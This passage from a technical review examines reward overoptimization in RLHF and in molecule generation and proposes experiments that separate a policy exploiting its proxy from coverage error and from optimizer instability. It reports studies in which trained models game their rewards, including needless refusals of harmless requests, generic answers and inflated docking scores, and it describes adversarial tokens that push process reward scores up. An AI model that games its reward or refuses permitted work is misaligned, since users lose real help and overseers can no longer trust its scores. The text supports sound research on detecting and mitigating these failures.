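The term $\hat f - f_\infty$ is the error due to limited data, including any error from using the same sample for the generator and the predictor. The term $f_\infty - f^*$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, because the predictor is too simple to match the truth everywhere. This second error tends to grow as the generated molecules become less like the known ones.

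To measure both parts, Kajino and colleagues treated an existing predictor of potency against the protein CCR5 as the truth, much as other researchers use a gold reward model. With 128 training molecules, the error that more data could not remove was about twice the error from limited data. Generators trained on different samples were also similar to one another. Kajino and colleagues infer that the limited-data error came mainly from the sample's small size and hardly at all from reusing it.

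This supports Langevin and colleagues on one point, because a generator that had exploited chance patterns in its own sample should have differed from generators trained on other samples. But the larger part of the error could still include mistakes that every generator exploited. True potency was higher than for randomly built molecules (6.8 against 5.8, on a scale where each point means a tenfold difference), so the generators' success was overestimated, but they did no harm.

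Kajino and colleagues also criticize the use of controls trained on separate data. In ordinary machine learning, a test set supplies correct answers, and averaging over them gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy. In molecule design, researchers instead use the second half of the data to train another predictor, which has its own errors. The resulting error in the estimated bias and the limited-data bias itself both shrink in proportion to $1/N$ as the number of molecules $N$ grows, so more data doesn't reduce the error relative to the bias.

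They recommend the *bootstrap* instead. The researcher draws a new sample at random from the original data, with repeats allowed, and trains a predictor and a generator on it. Both this predictor and the original one then score the generated molecules. The amount by which the new predictor's scores exceed the original's is an estimate of the bias, and the researcher averages 20 such estimates. The error then shrinks in proportion to $1/N^2$. In the experiments, the bootstrap underestimated the bias but still made the performance estimates more accurate.

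Another of their remedies resembles a KL penalty. They pushed the generator to imitate steps that could build the known molecules, which kept its output closer to the data. This reduced the error that more data could not remove, but it also reduced the true potency of the generated molecules. A chemist who measured only the gap between predicted and true potency would have considered the remedy a success.

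In *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations*, Gendreau, Turk and colleagues (2023) used a neural network in place of a laboratory to assign a "true" value to any molecule. Many of the molecules selected after optimization were false positives, even when the predictors had done very well in ordinary tests. The researchers call it "hacking" whenever the predicted score rises too far and the real score stalls or falls, a definition that would cover both sides' accounts of the earlier experiment.

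A review by Liu and Liu (2026), *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, lists reward exploitation and predictor bias as separate failures, but predictor bias can lead to reward exploitation. It notes that docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein, rise strongly with the molecule's size, so adding atoms can inflate them. A generator that makes ever larger molecules because they score better is exploiting that bias.

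### Did training create the failure?

Another approach is to compare a model's outputs before and after training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take images and text as input. The main task was to answer harmless requests about an image and refuse risky ones. The rewards were written formulas, and a much larger model from the same family judged the results.

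Yao and colleagues defined four measures:

- The *reward hacking rate* is the share of the trained model's responses that the judge labels as hacking, for example because they refuse a harmless request or give a generic answer.
- The *newly rewarded failure rate* is the same share, but only among requests on which the trained model's response earns a higher reward than the starting model's.
- The *reward-oracle gap* is the average change in quality from the starting model to the trained one, with the judge scoring both responses from 0 to 10. A negative value means that training made responses worse.
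- The *worse rate* is the share of requests on which the judge scores the trained model lower.

An "outcome-only" reward depended mainly on whether the model refused. An "answer-aware" reward also gave credit for words that appeared in a reference answer. The table shows results for clearly harmless and clearly risky requests.

| Model size (parameters) | Hacking rate, outcome-only | Hacking rate, answer-aware | Change in quality, answer-aware | Worse rate, answer-aware |
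|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

With the outcome-only reward, average quality fell by 0.98 points for the smallest model and by 0.64 for the largest. When Yao and colleagues added borderline requests, the smallest model's hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. A third reward, which also gave credit for naming objects in the image, led to slightly more hacking than the answer-aware reward at every model size.

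The newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the overall hacking rate in several settings, with both rewards. Yao and colleagues take this as confirmation that training creates new failures instead of carrying over old ones. Suppose reward rises on 50 of 100 requests, and the judge labels 30 of those responses and 10 of the others as hacking. The overall rate is 40% and the newly rewarded rate is 60%, so the failures are concentrated where the reward rose.

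But the measure does not check whether the starting model had already failed on the same requests. The reward deducted 0.01 points per word. If the starting model needlessly refused a request in 30 words and the trained model refuses it in 10, the reward rises by 0.2 and the refusal counts as newly rewarded, even though the failure is not new. In principle, all 30 failures in the example could be of this kind.

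The newly rewarded rate also usually misses the failure one would most want to count, which is training that turns a good answer into a needless refusal. On a harmless request, the outcome-only reward gives 1.5 points for answering and deducts 1.5 for refusing, so this change usually lowers the reward and the rate leaves it out. The refusal would have to be about 300 words shorter than the answer to make up the 3-point difference.

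Training could produce such refusals even though they lower the reward, because mistakes on risky requests carried so much weight that an uncertain model did better by refusing. On a risky request, refusing scored +3 and answering scored −3, and 36% of the clear-cut training requests were risky. A model that could not tell risky requests from harmless ones would average about +0.12 by refusing everything and −0.12 by answering everything, before the deduction for length. This is closer to a badly weighted objective than to exploitation of an overrated output, since the reward did not overrate any single needless refusal.

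Direct comparisons with the starting model are better evidence that training did harm. With the outcome-only reward, the judge scored the 32-billion-parameter model below its starting point on 54.9% of requests. Weaknesses that the starting model already had cannot explain that decline. All of these runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04, which did not prevent the damage, but Yao and colleagues did not report a run without a KL penalty.

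They also trained models on a deliberately absurd reward, which gave 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal and at most 1 point for anything else. The 8-billion-parameter model's hacking rate was 45.5% under the training algorithm DAPO and more than 67% under RLOO. The reward was equally wrong before both runs, so its initial error cannot explain the difference. According to Yao and colleagues, RLOO passes extreme rewards on to the policy more efficiently. With the smallest model, RLOO reached high reward soonest.

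## What happens when the proxy is repaired instead of the optimizer restrained?

If a proxy's errors caused a decline, correcting them should help even when the policy is free to move as far as before. A KL penalty can help whatever the cause, but a better proxy should do little for a policy that failed because of unstable training. Suppose a repair has an 80% chance of helping if the policy was exploiting its proxy, the same chance if the cause was coverage error, and a 10% chance if it was optimizer failure. With the earlier invented priors of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, a successful repair raises the probability of exploitation to 0.61 and of coverage error to 0.36, and lowers that of optimizer failure to 0.03. The engineer can be fairly sure that the proxy was at fault. But the ratio of exploitation to coverage error stays at five to three, because correcting an error helps whether or not the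 policy was exploiting it.

### Why more of the same data may not help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats overoptimization as distribution shift. It argues that a reward model fitted to the reference policy's answers is *inconsistent* for the new policy, meaning that its estimates would not approach the right values even with unlimited data.

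Suppose answers improve with length up to 200 words and then get worse, but the reward model can only represent a steady trend with length. If the reference policy nearly always writes fewer than 200 words, the best-fitting trend is upward, and a million more comparisons of its answers won't change that. Once the policy being trained writes 300-word answers, the trend that best fits its outputs is downward.

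A reward model that could represent the true curve would not have this problem, given enough data at every length. The argument therefore assumes that the reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, as any real one probably is.

### Making old comparisons count differently

The obvious remedy is to have people compare the new policy's answers, but that is slow and expensive. *Importance weighting* reuses the old comparisons and changes how much each one counts. A comparison between answers $a$ and $b$ gets the weight

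$$w(a,b) = \frac{\pi(a)\,\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

Suppose 10% of the reference policy's answers are long, but 80% of the new policy's are. The table shows what happens to 1,000 old comparisons.

| Answers compared | Comparisons | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short | 810 | 0.049 | 40 |
| One short, one long | 180 | 1.78 | 320 |
| Two long | 10 | 64 | 640 |

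The last column matches what 1,000 comparisons of the new policy's answers would contain, so the reward model now learns mainly about long answers.

But reweighting adds no new labels. The reward model still learns about pairs of long answers from only ten judgments, and if the raters got two of them wrong, those two mistakes now carry a weight of 128 out of 1,000. The paper's bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a largest weight of 64 requires roughly 4,000 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. And if the old data contain no gibberish, reweighting them can't train the reward model to score gibberish low.

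### Results on summaries and chat

The method was first tried on a toy problem in which a policy chooses points on a plane and the reward model is a tiny neural network. With ordinary training, true reward rose and then fell. When the reward model was retrained with exact weights after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible in three rounds.

In the main language-model experiments, they retrained the reward model after every 100,000 samples. Each time, they also made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the reward model should now be most accurate near that policy. A gold model with 8 billion parameters supplied the labels and judged the results. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's reference answer. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

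| Task and policy size | Before training | DPO | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Reweighting, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1 billion | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5 billion | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8 billion | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9 billion | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1 billion | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
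| Chat, Qwen 1.5 billion | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains over ordinary reinforcement learning were large for summaries and about 3 points for chat. Only the first row averages several runs. The researchers also trained the 1-billion-parameter summarizer the ordinary way with different KL coefficients, and none matched the new method's reward frontier, so a better-chosen penalty would not have produced the same gain.

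### How much of the gain came from the repair?

Much of the improvement came from moving the KL reference. The 1-billion-parameter summarizer won 59.6% of comparisons after ordinary training and 71.7% after training with the full method. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement. This is the reference-reset technique described earlier, which other researchers proposed at about the same time. The remaining 4 points are better evidence of a repair, but each win rate comes from a single run.

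The weights were also nearly equal in the language-model experiments. Exact weights vary so much for long texts that the researchers capped them at 10 and raised them to the power 0.001. This limited the largest possible weight to about 1.002, while a comparison that the new policy was a billion times less likely to produce still had a weight of about 0.98. In a two-round test without the cap, a power of 0.03 made the weights much more unequal, but the win rate was 72.2%, slightly below the 74.3% with a power of 0.001. The natural control would be a power of zero, which retrains the reward model with every comparison weighted equally. Without that control, one can't tell how much the reweighting contributed beyond the effect of retraining the reward model.

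The effect of timing also fits the theory poorly. The theory calls for a new reward model after every policy update, but retraining more often than every 100,000 samples gave a worse frontier. The researchers suspect that the cause is the value function, which estimates the score the policy can expect. They reset it after each retraining, and it guides the policy badly until it becomes accurate again. If so, repairing the proxy frequently causes a small failure in the optimizer.

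### Keeping the policy where the reward model has data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* steers the policy away from answers unlike the reward model's training data, but leaves the reward model's errors in place. It therefore restrains the optimizer rather than repairing the proxy. Unlike a KL penalty, the restraint depends on how well the training data covers an answer, not on how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

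The reward model gets a second output, which learns to predict the next token in the reward model's training answers. If that output gives a token a probability below 0.0001, the token is "unsupported". Policy training then assigns the token a fixed value lower than any supported token could receive, and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. A KL penalty, by contrast, applies to every departure from the reference. The policy that always opens with the same one of 1,000 familiar greetings has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference, but the support rule would not penalize it because that greeting is in the training data.

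The researchers trained a gold model with 8 billion parameters and used it to relabel 30,000 comparisons. They trained proxies of three sizes, between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters, on the relabeled comparisons. They then optimized Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, against each proxy.

To check that support matters, they paired each answer produced by ordinary training with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. The proxy agreed with the gold model about which was better in 75.9% of pairs with supported answers and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The corresponding figures were 71.6% and 62.3% in one further run, and 74.8% and 59.0% in another.

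Unsupported tokens became more common as overoptimization began, but they remained rare under the support rule. Gold reward kept rising under that rule with all three proxies, while it eventually declined under most of the alternatives, which included a KL penalty and ensembles. The researchers also ran the KL penalty with several coefficients and plotted gold reward against KL divergence. Gold reward fell under the KL penalty at divergences where it was still rising under the support rule.

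Policies equally far from the reference suffered noticeably different amounts of damage, which suggests that coverage matters rather than distance itself. Optimizing within the supported region still raised gold reward, even though the proxy misjudged about a quarter of the pairs there. Its errors on familiar answers may have behaved more like harmless noise.

The method also did well in a test that used GPT-4o as the judge in place of human raters. The policy trained without a penalty beat the starting model in 50.8% of comparisons at step 79 but only 46.8% at step 158. With the support rule, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 61.5%.

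### Reasons for caution about coverage

Length could explain some of the difference in accuracy. A single unsupported token makes the whole answer unsupported. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, about 10% of 100-token answers will contain one, compared with about 39% of 500-token answers. Without a penalty, the policy's answers grew almost to the maximum length, so the unsupported group probably contained many of the longest answers. A reward model that misjudges long answers would do badly on that group even if rare tokens had no effect on its accuracy.

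The unsupported answers also came from a policy that was optimizing the proxy. The proxy may have been inaccurate on them because they were unfamiliar, or because training had selected the unfamiliar answers that the proxy overrated. If the proxy nearly always erred in favor of the optimized policy's answer, unfamiliarity alone would be a poor explanation.

The support rule also acts on problems other than coverage error. If an unstable training run produced garbled text, that text would contain unsupported tokens too, and the rule would suppress them. But the false refusals that Liu and colleagues found consist of ordinary sentences, which a policy could probably write without any unsupported tokens. The researchers say that their method assumes the reward model has learned its training data well, and that unfamiliar prompts need further study.

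### An error can come from poor coverage and still attract the optimizer

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. The first is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. Raters compare the first answer 1,000 times with the second but only once with the third. Under the usual model of noisy preferences, the better answer wins a single comparison with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73%.

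The other 27% of the time, the third answer wins its only comparison. The reward model can fit that result perfectly by scoring the third answer infinitely higher than the first, so thin coverage alone is enough to lead a policy that optimizes the score to a worthless answer.

But thin coverage causes an equally extreme error in the other 73% of cases, when the reward model scores the third answer infinitely *lower* than the first. That error does no harm, because the policy avoids the answer. Missing data make the score wrong in both cases, but only overestimates matter because the optimizer favors high scores. When the policy chooses the third answer because of its inflated score, it is exploiting a coverage error.

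Zhu and colleagues repair the reward model by softening its labels. After each pass through the data, they replace every label with a mixture of its old value and the reward model's current prediction. Scores for answers that raters have compared many times move quickly, before the labels change much. When an answer has only one comparison, the label drifts toward 50–50 before the score moves far, so the reward model never becomes confident. In their language-model experiment, true reward kept growing with this method, while ordinary reward models led to overoptimization within a few thousand steps. They attribute overoptimization to variance in the preference data but accept that bias may also contribute.

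Reweighting can also remove an error that the optimizer has clearly exploited. In the earlier example of the one-in-a-thousand fault, with $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy produces the worthless type 96% of the time. Among 100,000 comparisons of the reference policy's outputs, only about 200 pair a worthless output with a good one, so they have little influence on the reward model. Reweighting to match the optimal policy gives each of those 200 a weight of about 42 and an ordinary comparison a weight of 0.002. The 200 then carry about 98% of the total weight (ignoring the small chance of a pair with two worthless outputs), and if the raters judged them correctly, the retrained reward model should stop overrating the worthless type.

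The weights are largest on the outputs whose share the policy has increased most, so the repair works here *because* the policy moved toward the proxy's error. Most people would call the original failure exploitation, yet a distribution-shift correction fixes it. The success of reweighting or of the support rule is therefore evidence about where the proxy's error came from, but it doesn't settle whether the policy was exploiting that error.

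### Labels for the optimized policy's own answers

New labels can correct errors that reweighting cannot. The engineer samples answers from the optimized policy, has people compare them, adds the comparisons to the data, and retrains the reward model and the policy. If the policy has started writing something absent from the old data, the raters now see it.

The labels have to be informative, though. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* includes a comparison method that retrains the reward model on the policy's new answers without asking anyone to judge them. The method samples ten answers to each prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and treats an answer from the largest group as better than one from any other group. For summaries, it did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, at 57.1% against 62.9% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 72.8% against 80.5% for the Qwen model.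 If the policy is exploiting the reward model, the answers in the largest group may be the exploit, and retraining would then reinforce the error.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies rounds of retraining on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. Overoptimization tended to decrease with each round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the gains diminished.

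### When each repair exposes another error

A proxy may have more than one serious fault. Suppose good answers are worth 5 and the proxy scores them correctly, but it gives scores of 9, 8 and 7 to three kinds of worthless answer. The first round of optimization finds the kind that scores 9. Raters reject it, and the retrained proxy scores it at 0. The second round finds the kind that scores 8, and the third finds the kind that scores 7. True reward is zero in the first three rounds and reaches 5 only in the fourth, even though every repair fixed the error it targeted.

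If a policy lands on a new kind of overrated answer after every repair, it is probably exploiting the proxy. A policy that drifted for reasons unrelated to its score should land on underrated answers about as often as on overrated ones. An engineer who gave up after one repair would not see this pattern, and might conclude that the proxy's errors had not caused the failure. The shrinking overoptimization on AlpacaFarm suggests that the supply of damaging errors does not stay constant, at least on that benchmark.

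A repair can also come too late to help a policy. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, starting each round from the original policy was reliable, though it limited how flexibly the policy could be optimized. With other starting policies, training often failed to recover from early overoptimization. One likely reason is that a policy can only learn from answers it produces. If the first round has made good answers as rare as one in a million, another 100,000 samples will contain none about 90% of the time, and even a perfect reward model would then have no good answers to reward. Moving the KL reference to the damaged policy would make recovery even harder, because the penalty would discourage a return to the original behavior. An engineer who retrains the reward model and sees no improvement should therefore try again from the original policy before ruling out the proxy as the cause.

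## Which experiments would separate the explanations?

Repairing a proxy can show that its errors mattered, but it usually can't show whether the policy was exploiting them. Other comparisons can help determine that. It makes sense to start with those that need little compute, since some use only the checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) from finished runs.

The table lists the main tests and what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause. It again leaves out the selection effect.

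| Test | Extra training | Exploitation | Coverage error | Optimizer failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the proxy while true reward falls | None | Proxy rises | Proxy rises | Proxy falls, if it measures the damage |
| Compare true reward at equal KL, with and without the penalty | None, if the runs exist | No firm prediction | About equal | Higher with the penalty, if it steadies training |
| Remove the penalty and continue | Part of a run | Decline returns, proxy rises | Decline returns, proxy rises | Decline may return, proxy falls |
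| Shuffle the uncertainty scores | One run | Benefit disappears | Benefit disappears | Any benefit remains |
| Train on the true reward | One run | No decline | No decline | Decline remains |
| Move a policy equally far without the proxy | One run, perhaps a second proxy | Proxy much more accurate on the new policy | Proxy equally wrong on the new policy | Proxy accurate on both |
| Repair the proxy | New labels and a run | Helps | Helps | Doesn't help |

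Moving a policy equally far without the proxy is the only test that clearly separates exploitation from coverage error. The other tests mostly show whether the proxy was at fault. All of these tests need several random seeds.

### True reward at equal KL divergence

The engineer trains policies with several penalty coefficients, including zero, and saves checkpoints often. For each checkpoint they measure the KL divergence of whole answers, the proxy score and the true reward on new prompts. They then plot true reward against KL divergence.

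If the curves coincide, as they did for Gao and colleagues, the penalty only limited how far the policy moved, and its success provides no evidence beyond what early stopping provides. If the penalized curve is higher, the penalty had some other effect, which could be making the updates more stable. Exploitation could produce either result, because any extra proxy score the penalty brings at a given distance may come from good outputs or overrated ones.

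Noise can make different curves look the same. With three runs per setting and a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs, a difference of less than about 0.3 could easily be chance, so the engineer should report the smallest difference the experiment could have detected.

The two policies may also be at different stages of training. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that when a policy passes through a given KL divergence, longer training might find a policy with higher reward at the same divergence, so they trained each policy roughly to convergence. The engineer can't always do this for both policies, because an unpenalized policy may not converge until its KL divergence is very large. Also comparing the policies at equal proxy scores gives some protection.

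*iADD* (2026) makes a similar two-way comparison for image generators, measuring diversity with the reward fixed at 0.38 and reward with diversity fixed at 1.285. A KL penalty made training more robust to reward hacking, but the paper's own method without a penalty gave a better balance of reward and diversity. Matching on only one quantity could have hidden a loss in the other.

The engineer also has to measure the distance reliably. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) estimated KL divergence with a classifier trained to tell the reward model's training data from the policy's behavior. Subtracting this estimate did not help at any of four coefficients from 0.01 to 10. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the classifier too, so the penalty's failure was not evidence against exploitation.

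### Moving equally far without the proxy

A *matched-distance control* is a second policy, trained on a different objective until its KL divergence from the reference matches that of the policy trained on the proxy. The engineer obtains trusted ratings of both policies' outputs and measures how much the proxy overrates each set. If it overrates the first policy's outputs more, the excess is evidence of exploitation.

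In the toy model with three worlds, true reward at distance 9 is 0.9. The proxy scores the optimized policy at 9 in both the exploitation and coverage worlds, an error of 8.1, but the control policy separates the two.

| World | Error on optimized policy | Error on control policy | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 8.1 | About 0 | About 8.1 |
| Coverage error | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Optimizer failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

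If the problem is coverage, the proxy overrates everything at that distance, but if it is exploitation, the proxy overrates only what the optimizer found. If the optimizer failed, the engineer finds no error in the proxy's scores for either policy, even though true reward has fallen.

In a real experiment, the result will depend on the control's objective. The policy that always uses the same greeting moves 6.9 nats, but the proxy scores its answers as accurately as before. Compared with that control, almost any failure would look like exploitation. The control should change the content of the answers and move them about as far from the proxy's training data as the optimized policy does. One way to check this is to compare the share of each policy's answers that contain tokens the proxy's training data do not support, which *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported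 Regularization* measures.

An independently trained proxy is a more natural objective for the control, because it also pushes the policy toward good answers. But if both proxies overrate long answers, both policies will write them, the excess will be near zero, and the engineer would mistake exploitation of a shared error for coverage error. Running one control with an independent proxy and another with an unrelated objective shows how much the answer depends on the choice of objective.

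*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example in which the distance a policy moves doesn't determine the proxy's average error. Three outputs are worthless and equally common. The proxy correctly scores two of them at 0 and wrongly scores the third at 1, so its average error starts at 0.33. A policy that moves 0.280 nats toward a correctly scored output reduces the error to 0.15, while one that moves 0.013 nats toward the overrated output raises it to 0.40.

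The control requires at least one more training run, and the ratings may cost more than the computing. If the proxy's error has a standard deviation of 2 across outputs, rating 400 outputs from each policy measures the excess to within about 0.3, ignoring differences between runs.

Literature searches found no study that trained a policy to the same KL divergence on an unrelated objective and then measured the first proxy's error. The closest robot example is *CriticHack*, which compared policies trained on a learned reward with policies trained on the simulator's record of success, including at equal distances.

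The 25 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained provide another close match, though the researchers did not present the comparison as a control. Picking the best of 64 summaries moves the policy about 3.2 nats, whichever reward model is used. On average, the models scored the summaries they picked 0.53 higher than those picked by models with different pretraining, though some of that difference is the selection effect.

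In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. Adding 100 optimized tokens to eight flawed math solutions raised one model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954, but adding the same number of random tokens produced mostly low scores. Random tokens are just as unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the increase.

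### Shuffling an uncertainty penalty

An uncertainty penalty might help because it identifies the proxy's errors, or because it disrupts training enough to limit the damage. To tell which, the engineer can calculate the usual deductions, then randomly reassign them among answers to the same prompt. This keeps the average deduction the same (1 in this example, with $\lambda = 1$).

| Answer | Proxy score | Correct deduction | Penalized score | Shuffled deduction | Score after shuffling |
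|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The correct deductions move B into first place. Over many random shuffles, every answer loses an average of 1 point, so training doesn't consistently favor B over A. If true reward recovers just as well with shuffled deductions, the benefit can't come from targeting the proxy's errors. The shuffled penalty makes the scores noisier, which may slow training, so the engineer should also compare the policies at equal KL divergence.

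Subtracting the same constant from every answer's score is a weaker control, because many training algorithms compare each score with the average for its prompt, so the constant cancels out.

The shuffled deductions have to match the ordinary ones in size throughout training, because size can affect the result. Once the penalty stops discouraging uncertain answers, they may become more common and the average deduction may grow. The engineer can correct for this by rescaling the shuffled deductions to the average and spread at the same step of the ordinary penalized run. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* reports that a penalty weight of 10 worked best, but that with a weight of 50 the policy failed to explore and learn a stable strategy. Coste and colleagues found much less sensitivity to the weight in their ensembles.

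Shuffling also destroys any link between uncertainty and unfamiliarity. The correct penalty could therefore outperform the shuffled one only because it discourages unfamiliar answers, including good ones. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that its penalty eliminated overoptimization in a summarization task but also lowered the proxy score. It suggests that the score may have fallen because the penalty limited exploration of unfamiliar outputs, good or bad.

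A more careful version would shuffle deductions only among answers that are about equally unlikely under the reference policy. If the unshuffled penalty still performs better, its uncertainty scores contain useful information beyond distance from that policy. Uncertainty scores can contain such information in principle. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several penalties with the true error of a learned dynamics model and found that successful penalties can assign low uncertainty far from the recorded data.

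Even this version can't separate exploitation from coverage error, because knowing where the proxy is wrong helps with both. It can also miss exploitation of an error that all the reward models share.

Searches found no published experiment with a shuffled, random or constant uncertainty penalty. Yu and colleagues came closest to the opposite control when they used the dynamics model's actual error as the penalty. Both that penalty and one based on disagreement between models did significantly better than no penalty. Replacing the largest of the models' uncertainty estimates with their average barely changed the return (4,141 against 4,166), so the penalty did not need to be very precise. A shuffled penalty would have tested whether the penalty needed to be informative at all.

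*A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (2023) compared its usual uncertainty penalty with a less suitable one. The usual penalty reflects uncertainty from gaps in what the model has learned, while the alternative reflects how random the model predicts the environment to be. On a simulated robot in a deterministic environment, the usual penalty did significantly better in all but one setting. This suggests that the kind of uncertainty matters, but predicted randomness may still be higher where the model is wrong, so the alternative can't be treated as an uninformed penalty.

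### Removing the penalty

The engineer can also take a policy that has recovered, remove the penalty and continue training against the same proxy. A second copy of the policy should train with the penalty for the same number of steps, to check whether extra training alone does harm.

In the toy model, the decline returns in all three worlds, so its return shows only that the penalty was still restraining something, not that the model was exploiting its proxy. Whether the proxy rises or falls can then help to identify optimizer failure, as it does in the original run.

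If the decline does not return, the penalty may have helped training get past a temporary instability, or moved the policy to a region where the proxy has fewer errors to exploit. The continued run may also have been too short. It should last long enough to reach the KL divergence at which the original run failed.

The outputs can also help separate the explanations. Suppose the original policy filled its answers with apologies, which the proxy overrates. If the apologies return after the penalty is removed, researchers can delete them from each answer and check whether the proxy's score falls. If the run instead produces broken text with low scores, its optimizer probably has a fault.

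Restoring the penalty afterwards repeats the test in the other direction. True reward may not recover if the policy has nearly stopped producing good answers, so a failed recovery is weak evidence.

The reference resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested partly remove the penalty, because each reset cancels the penalty for the distance already covered. Their 1-billion-parameter summarizer did better with resets, so staying close to the original policy was not essential. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation* (2022) compared a risk penalty applied only during training with one applied only when choosing actions afterwards, and the best results required both. Training did not resume without the penalty, so the comparison can't show whether a decline would have returned.

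### Mixed causes

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) lists two prevailing explanations of overoptimization: reward models score outputs unlike their training data, and they learn misleading correlations. Both can be true of the same run, and the optimizer can also be unstable, so measuring how much each contributes is more useful than choosing one cause.

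Suppose the proxy overrates the reference policy's outputs by 1 point on average, those of a control policy equally far from the reference by 2.5, and the optimized policy's by 6. Of the final error, 1 point (17%) was present before training, 1.5 points (25%) came with moving that far from the reference, and 3.5 points (58%) were specific to optimizing this proxy. Wahi similarly suggests subtracting the starting gap to distinguish initial error from error that optimization amplified.

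These are shares of the proxy's error, not of the fall in true reward. Suppose true reward falls from 2.5 to 0.9 when the engineer trains on the proxy, and from 2.5 to 2.1 when the engineer trains on the true reward. Then 0.4 of the 1.6-point fall, or 25%, occurs without any proxy error. The engineer should report both calculations, with the range across seeds.

The share assigned to each cause can also depend on the order in which the engineer removes them. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a limit on the proxy's error that multiplies its error on its own training data by a factor for how far the policy has moved from those data. If these factors are 2 and 4, the product is 8. Halving either one first lowers the product by 4, and halving the other afterwards lowers it by only 2. In such a case, it is clearer to report how much each change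 would lower the total than to assign percentages that add up to 100.

Tiwari and colleagues estimated how much of a policy's gain came from style after it was trained on a process reward model's scores. Training raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing the solutions without changing the mathematics lowered it to 0.472. They attribute the lost 0.169, or 43% of the gain, to style. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems never exceeded about 4%. They did not also rephrase the original policy's solutions, which would have shown how much of the drop came from rephrasing itself. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rephrasing lowered a larger model's scores by only 0.02 on average.

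### Diagnosis without trusted labels

Several of these tests seem to require knowing the true reward, but a crossed comparison avoids this. The engineer trains proxies $A$ and $B$ independently, optimizes a policy against each to the same KL divergence, and has both proxies score both policies. The average excess error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[A(\pi_A)+B(\pi_B)-A(\pi_B)-B(\pi_A)\bigr].$$

If $A$ scores its own policy 6 and the other 4, while $B$ scores its own policy 5.5 and the other 3.9, the excess is $(6 - 4 + 5.5 - 3.9)/2 = 1.8$. Each policy's true reward enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Calculating the excess of 0.53 among Eisenstein and colleagues' models therefore did not require human ratings of the winning summaries. The scores need a common scale, such as standard deviations on the reference policy's outputs.

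Errors that both proxies share also cancel, so the result can miss a large exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues make this criticism of an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained two reward models on separate parts of their data and used one to check a policy trained on the other. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point, but both models had the same pretraining data, so the gap may have understated the problem.

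Editing answers can expose some errors that reward models share. An engineer who suspects that the models overrate length can pad answers with repetition and check whether the scores rise. No human rating is needed, because the repetition plainly adds nothing. Wahi describes a planted test question whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A system that gives that answer may have gained access to the answer key, though coincidence or a fault in the test could also explain it.

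The policy's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text, may also give a warning. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found clear differences in hidden states between eight overoptimized responses and eight normal ones. The sample is small, and a difference between good and bad responses does not show that the proxy caused the bad ones.

None of these methods can establish that true reward fell. Even a few hundred careful human ratings, concentrated on the highest-scoring answers, would help show whether it did.

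### When to skip the diagnosis

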